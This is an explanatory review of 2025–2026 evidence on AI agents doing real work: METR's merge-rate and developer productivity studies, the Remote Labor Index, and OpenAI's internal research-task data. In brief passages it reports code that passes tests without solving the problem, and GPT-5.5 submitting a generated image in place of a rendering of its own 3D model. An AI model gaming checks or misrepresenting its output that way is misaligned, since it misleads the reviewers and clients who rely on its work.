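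METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a run's code fit to merge. If the code had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers took to do the whole job. Code that passed the tests but was not fit to merge could therefore still save nearly an hour, before counting the time to brief the agent. The estimates are very rough, because METR's reviewers made them by comparing the agent's code with a human version they had not written.

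Both projects are large and have hundreds of contributors, so they insist on documentation and consistent style. A start-up's prototype or a script that one scientist will run only a few times has lower standards, which the agent would have come closer to meeting. METR also made little effort to get the best performance from the model, and suggests that a better scaffold or project-specific instructions with good examples might have closed part of the gap.

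### Code that maintainers would merge

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with real maintainers and more models. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. These projects account for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the benchmark. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the code. Maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

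Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human changes to review, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's score by it, so a model with a raw score of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%.

Adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The five models had passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, an average of about 56%, so the average adjusted merge rate was about 32%. Even when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

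METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A small check supports this assumption, since good work failed the tests on only one of 27 problems.

The result is milder than August's, when none of the four runs that passed the tests could be merged. Four runs are too few to show a real difference, because all four would fail one time in 16 even if maintainers accepted half of such work. In March, METR also told maintainers to ignore whether the agent had written its own tests, a requirement that all four August runs had failed. The March changes were smaller too, averaging about 17 lines of code in the human versions, compared with more than 500 in August.

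METR's March study gave each agent one attempt and no feedback, so its claim is weaker than The Decoder's report that about half of the solutions that passed the tests would never get into the projects. Human contributors usually get comments, make corrections and resubmit, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The study is good evidence that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided. It does not show how much work agents could get merged with a reviewer's help.

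The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly better, but many of its failures now involved only code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

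### Tasks that need judgement

Much of research lacks the kind of tests that show, at least in part, whether code works. In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues assessed how far public models could speed up AI research and included tasks in which the agent has to decide what is good or worth doing.

One messy task was designing an evaluation, which means choosing an ability worth measuring and a test that people cannot misread or game. METR's researchers, who do this work professionally, found none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Another messy task was scoring philosophical arguments, at which the models did worse than people.

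METR had used a similar exercise in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). One was a set of rated conceptual arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Another was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Speedrun results can be compared by time, but the obvious standard for an argument is what careful people think of it. This makes the argument results harder to interpret, because a model that disagrees with the human raters loses marks even where the raters are wrong.

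Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more creative tests, also said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The verdict on evaluation design is less bleak than "none useful" suggests. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer models' rating is compatible with "none useful" if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one METR would choose to run. In that case, models improved over the year, but a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero.

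### Whether the gap is growing

Agents clearly do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but for forecasts it matters more whether the gap stays the same. A constant gap only delays progress on messy tasks. If time horizons double every four months, a tenfold gap in horizons would put messy tasks 13 months behind tidy ones. If the gap keeps growing, so does the delay, and eventually results on tidy tasks are of very little use for predicting results on messy ones.

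METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks suggests that the gap between them is a constant factor, within the narrow range it covers. The March study has the best data on whether the gap changes, and its main trend result suggests the gap is widening. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. METR calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew on the Sphinx problems and appeared to shrink on the scikit-learn ones.

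A gap can widen in percentage points without widening in the sense that matters for time horizons. On METR's sample, test scores rose from 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 15 months later. The next table uses the typical slope of METR's curves to show what would happen to the merge rate under two simple assumptions.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Growth of the gap |
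|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 32% | 66% | |
| Merged, if maintainers always accept half of what passes | 16% | 33% | From 16 points to 33, about 13 a year |
| Merged, if the horizon is always three times shorter | 15% | 43% | From 17 points to 23, about 5 a year |

In the last row, the gap grows by about five points a year even though the factor between the two horizons stays constant, because success rates move fastest when they are near 50%. METR's measured 9.6 points lies between the two rows, less than one standard error from either. The March data are therefore compatible both with a constant factor and with maintainers always rejecting half of what passes. In the second case, the merge rate could never rise above 50%, however well agents did on the tests.

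The study's averages also imply a factor of roughly three. A drop from 56% to 32% corresponds to a horizon about 3.2 times shorter, or between seven months and a year of progress at the doubling times METR has measured. The factor would be different if success rates fall more or less steeply with task length on SWE-bench than on METR's own tasks, which is possible.

Naam makes the strongest claim, that the gap between the benchmarks and real work inside AI companies grows every month. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that the task lengths implied by METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times those in Google's. He grants that a gap of up to tenfold was expected, because METR times skilled newcomers rather than specialists. But his benchmark figures are partly projections. They extend METR's chart to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities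 Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, and assume that every five points on the index double the task length. If that rule overstated recent growth on METR's tasks, the gap would seem to widen even if agents had done equally well on both kinds of work.

OpenAI's figures can also be read without the projection. Fitting METR's formula to its agents' success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives these horizons:

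| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's test tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved, which is consistent with Naam's view, though that estimate is extrapolated a long way from tasks of two hours or more. The 80% horizon also lagged far behind the 50% horizon on METR's tidy tasks in 2025. The slow growth Naam found may therefore come at least as much from the high success rate he chose as from the messiness of OpenAI's work.

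For work that depends on judgement, the only sign of a trend is two METR assessments made a year apart, and they aren't on a scale that can be compared with a doubling time. Matt Putz, a METR researcher on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

How the gap changes may also depend on how companies train their models. METR suggested in its August study that language models could judge messy work, rewarding good documentation and clear code the way tests reward correct answers. If that works, agents could catch up on the qualities that tests miss; otherwise, training would keep improving what a program can check, and the rest could fall further behind. A model that scores arguments worse than people do, as in the philosophy task, would be a poor judge of arguments in training, but judging whether a program follows a project's conventions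 may be considerably easier.

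## How agents performed on paid and everyday work

Since 2025 researchers have also measured AI on work that somebody wanted done anyway: changes to widely used software, projects that clients had paid freelancers for, and research inside AI companies. Some studies measure an agent working alone, and others measure a person working with one. Marcus's forecast of unreliable agents is about how far people can leave them to work, so the studies of agents alone test it most directly. A person with an unreliable agent can still get more done by catching its mistakes, or get less done by spending time checking useless work. Altman's forecast that agents would change what companies produce could come true whether agents work alone or with people.

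### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR ran its first field trial of AI tools between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. They had spent an average of five years on their projects and contributed about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

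Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Listing the tasks in advance prevented a common distortion, in which developers appear more productive with AI because they split one job into several. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent responding to reviewers, and usually recorded their screens.

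The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that would take two hours without AI.

| | Change in working time with AI | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
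| Measured | 19% more (interval 2–39% more) | 143 minutes |

The raw times showed a 34% slowdown. Becker and colleagues adjusted it to 19% because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

Developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI saved them time, even after months of using it. They were free to ignore the AI, so to lose time overall they must have used it on many tasks where it slowed them down, either because they did not notice or because they preferred working that way. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

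Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the AI's unreliability, the developers' overoptimism, their deep knowledge of the projects, the size and complexity of the code, and the unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

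Three of those causes would matter much less to a newcomer or on a small new project, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in those cases. The trial did not measure how often agents succeed on their own, because a person was in charge throughout. But when METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone on some of the trial's tasks, its code passed the tests in 38% of runs. At that success rate, handing over a task of 1.3 hours, the average in that test, saves time only if briefing the agent and checking its work take less than 30 minutes in total. The real limit is probably lower, because none of the code was ready to merge. One would expect a slowdown if agents were as unreliable as Marcus had forecast and their users did not know it.

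### Why METR's second trial is hard to read

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covered more than 800 tasks, and had a lower pay rate of $50 an hour. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, mainly because of what participants reported and who refused to take part.

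By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. One of the original participants was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. Others joined but withheld some tasks, and 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had done this because they did not want to risk having to do those tasks without AI.

Both kinds of selection make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If she submits only the six, the trial measures a 5% saving, although AI saves 23% across all ten. METR believes selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but it expects the missing developers to include the most active AI users.

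TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, because if the withheld tasks resembled the second group, leaving them out lowered the average speedup.

It is harder to tell which way other problems biased the results. Some developers ran several agents at once while working on something else, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other. Some were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

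METR's post calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase, while its *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer models as causing material acceleration. These statements are consistent if METR is fairly confident that AI now helps but very unsure how much. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, when it went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

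The same review covers company-level data from Faros AI, which analyses engineering teams' records. In Faros AI's panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual gains from AI persisted until May 2026. But code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers, but not the time the reviewers spent. If AI shifts work from the person writing code to the person checking it, individual developers can get faster without their team speeding up.

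### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents working alone complete projects that people had been paid to do. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers hired on Upwork to supply examples of past jobs. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the finished work that a professional delivered. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, graphic design, data analysis and other work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

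An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Any two evaluators agreed about 94% of the time.

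The first results appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added results for newer models in 2026. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Results published | Projects completed, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 2 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 3 | 1.3% |
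| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |

The Decoder reports 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, but the organisation that runs the index reports 15.8%, which matches a whole number of projects.

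The 2025 results are the best support in this field for Marcus's forecast, because the work was varied, agents did it unaided and people judged whether it was usable. Evaluators marked 46% of deliverables as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple interactive charts.

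The length of the projects does not fully explain these scores. Given GPT-5's horizon, METR's formula predicts a success rate of about 20% on software tasks as long as the median freelance project, but GPT-5 completed fewer than 2% of the projects. Much of the difference must come from the kind of work and how people scored it. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming because their evaluation platform could not easily display it, so the index contains little of the work that agents did best.

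The standard may also be slightly too high, because agents are always compared with a professional's finished job, and nobody measured how often a second freelancer would match the first. When METR had maintainers review human code that projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of it. If freelancers matched each other at that rate, dividing by 0.68 would raise Manus's score from 2.5% to 3.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 15.8% to 23%. Neither correction would change the conclusion about 2025.

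By 2026 the best agent completed more than six times as many projects as the best agent in the original results from about eight months earlier. Part of that rise came from better scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety now runs each model in its company's own coding agent, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises the work, and the first revises it until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The scores for the 2025 agents come from older set-ups, so it is unclear from them how much of the gain is due to the models. The scores in the last three rows of the table are more comparable with one another and still differ by a factor of 2.5, although Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50.

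The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge tuned to agree with people on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly but could not reliably operate the professional software needed to find faults. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, which an evaluator can detect only by opening the 3D model.

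The Center for AI Safety plotted agents' success rate against the time each project took a professional, and found that it stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Time horizons therefore do not work on this index. Current agents cannot transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% cannot be converted into a doubling time to compare with METR's graph. It does show that progress in 2026 reached well beyond software.

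Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect gains on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the projects too self-contained to show that AI could take over a profession. The briefs were complete, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved working with a client or a team, so the index leaves out harder work such as adapting when a client changes the brief halfway through.

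### Errands on the web

Manus and ChatGPT agent, which anyone could subscribe to in 2025, together completed at most nine of the 240 freelance projects. ChatGPT agent completed three, worth $520 out of a possible $144,000. But few subscribers had bought the agents for professional work such as designing engagement rings. The companies had advertised them for errands that need no professional skill, such as filling out forms and booking hotel rooms.

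Newport's story of the drop-down menu is a single case, so it gives no failure rate for everyday errands. On the OSWorld benchmark, OpenAI's Operator, an earlier consumer agent, completed 38% of the desktop jobs. The median job takes a person just under two minutes. At Operator's success rate, handing it over saves time only if writing the request and checking the result take less than 43 seconds together. Even an agent that never failed would save less than two minutes on that job. An agent is therefore worth having for errands this short only if it needs almost no supervision, and Marcus had forecast that agents would need more.

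GPT-5 completed four freelance projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it used a graphical desktop. These numbers are very small, but like the OSWorld results, they suggest that agents were particularly weak at using graphical interfaces in 2025.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In late November 2026, the dispute moved to data from the AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that charts based on METR's method are "badly misleading" about what agents can do and how fast they are improving. For OpenAI, he compares tasks of about 16 minutes, at an 80% success rate, with a METR-style projection of nearly nine hours, a 33-fold gap. He puts the original *AI 2027* curve more than 100 times too high.

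The two sides of this comparison use different counting methods. OpenAI explained its method in its September post on research acceleration and extended the results in its November post.

| | METR's horizons | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Prepared in advance, with complete instructions | Whatever researchers asked coding agents to do |
| Task length | Times of skilled newcomers, with estimates for many long tasks | An estimate of how long a person would need |
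| Success | A program scores the result | An AI agent classifies the session; uncertain outcomes are left out |
| Human help | None | September: successes with help count. November: unassisted successes only |

The last row matters most for the forecasts. In September OpenAI reported that success rates rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. If agents succeeded on 60 of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 30 alone. The November figures are for agents working unaided, so they are the ones to compare with METR's.

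OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Karpathy had said eleven months earlier that agents could not yet do an intern's job. The announcement does not refute him, since it describes researchers steering agents.

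METR's own experiments would have predicted gaps about as large as Naam's. In its pull-request test, contractors new to a project took 5.5 to 18.6 times as long as the maintainers on the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, its tasks would look shorter than METR's by a similar factor. Maintainers also rejected much of the code that passed its tests, which was equivalent to a horizon about three times shorter. Multiplying the two factors gives a gap of 18 to 60 times, a range that includes Naam's figures of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. This is only a plausibility check, because the first factor comes from only four problems and OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer. But it means that a 33-fold gap could exist even if neither METR nor OpenAI measured badly.

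A constant gap would mean a delay of about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam acknowledges that seven doublings would make up even a 100-fold difference, so his case against the forecasts depends on his other claim, that the gap is growing.

The evidence for that is thin. As he notes, Google has published data for only one period, which can't show a trend. The remaining evidence compares OpenAI's series, which shows slow growth only at the 80% success rate, with a projection of METR's chart.

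OpenAI's rates can also change without any change in the agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI reported that agents completed 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involve writing code for serving models. If those rates stayed fixed and researchers requested only these two kinds of job, increasing monitoring from a fifth of requests to three-fifths would raise the overall rate from 36% to 57%. The measured rate could also rise more slowly than the agents' ability, because OpenAI found that researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks over time, and those tasks may be harder than their length suggests.

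OpenAI's classifier may also introduce error. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge scored older models accurately but newer ones far too highly. A similar bias in the classifier would exaggerate the growth in OpenAI's success rates and understate Naam's gap. OpenAI reduces this risk by counting only tasks whose outcome it can establish.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI had success rates of 69% on communication and 58% on analysis between August and October, but 43% on building research infrastructure. The low rate on infrastructure is surprising because agents have done best on coding benchmarks. A message to colleagues can be good enough despite small flaws, but code for a training system has to work with everything around it. Tasks in some categories may also be longer, which could explain some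 of the difference.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, took up Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to argue against people who extrapolate the benchmarks. The main evidence on the other side appeared earlier in November, before Naam's post, when METR published a heavily redacted study of AI research at Anthropic. As Naam reports it, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blogger who follows AI closely, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

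The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines after that study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but disagreed with the project about 2027, putting the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives that year at somewhat under half. Naam responds to the METR study partly by citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He also objects that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

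Kwa (2026), one of the METR researchers behind the original graph, had reached a similar conclusion in July from a different starting point. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that increase and standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Other people at METR disagree with him, and the result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before agents. That assumption may be wrong, because developers using AI in METR's 2025 trial wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, and still finished more slowly.

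Agents that often fail can still speed up a company a great deal, but OpenAI's success rates suggest a limit to how much of the speedup comes from agents working alone. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of three-hour tasks. A researcher who delegated such tasks and did the failed ones herself would average 1.6 hours of her own work per task and get through them 1.85 times as fast, if briefing and checking the agents took no time. If that took half an hour per task, she would be 1.4 times as fast. Research also includes work that nobody delegates, which would reduce the speedup further. To double a researcher's output, agents would also have to do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or succeed much more often with a person correcting them along the way. Researchers did a lot of correcting in September, according to OpenAI's data. Infobae reports that by October they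 were also running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May.
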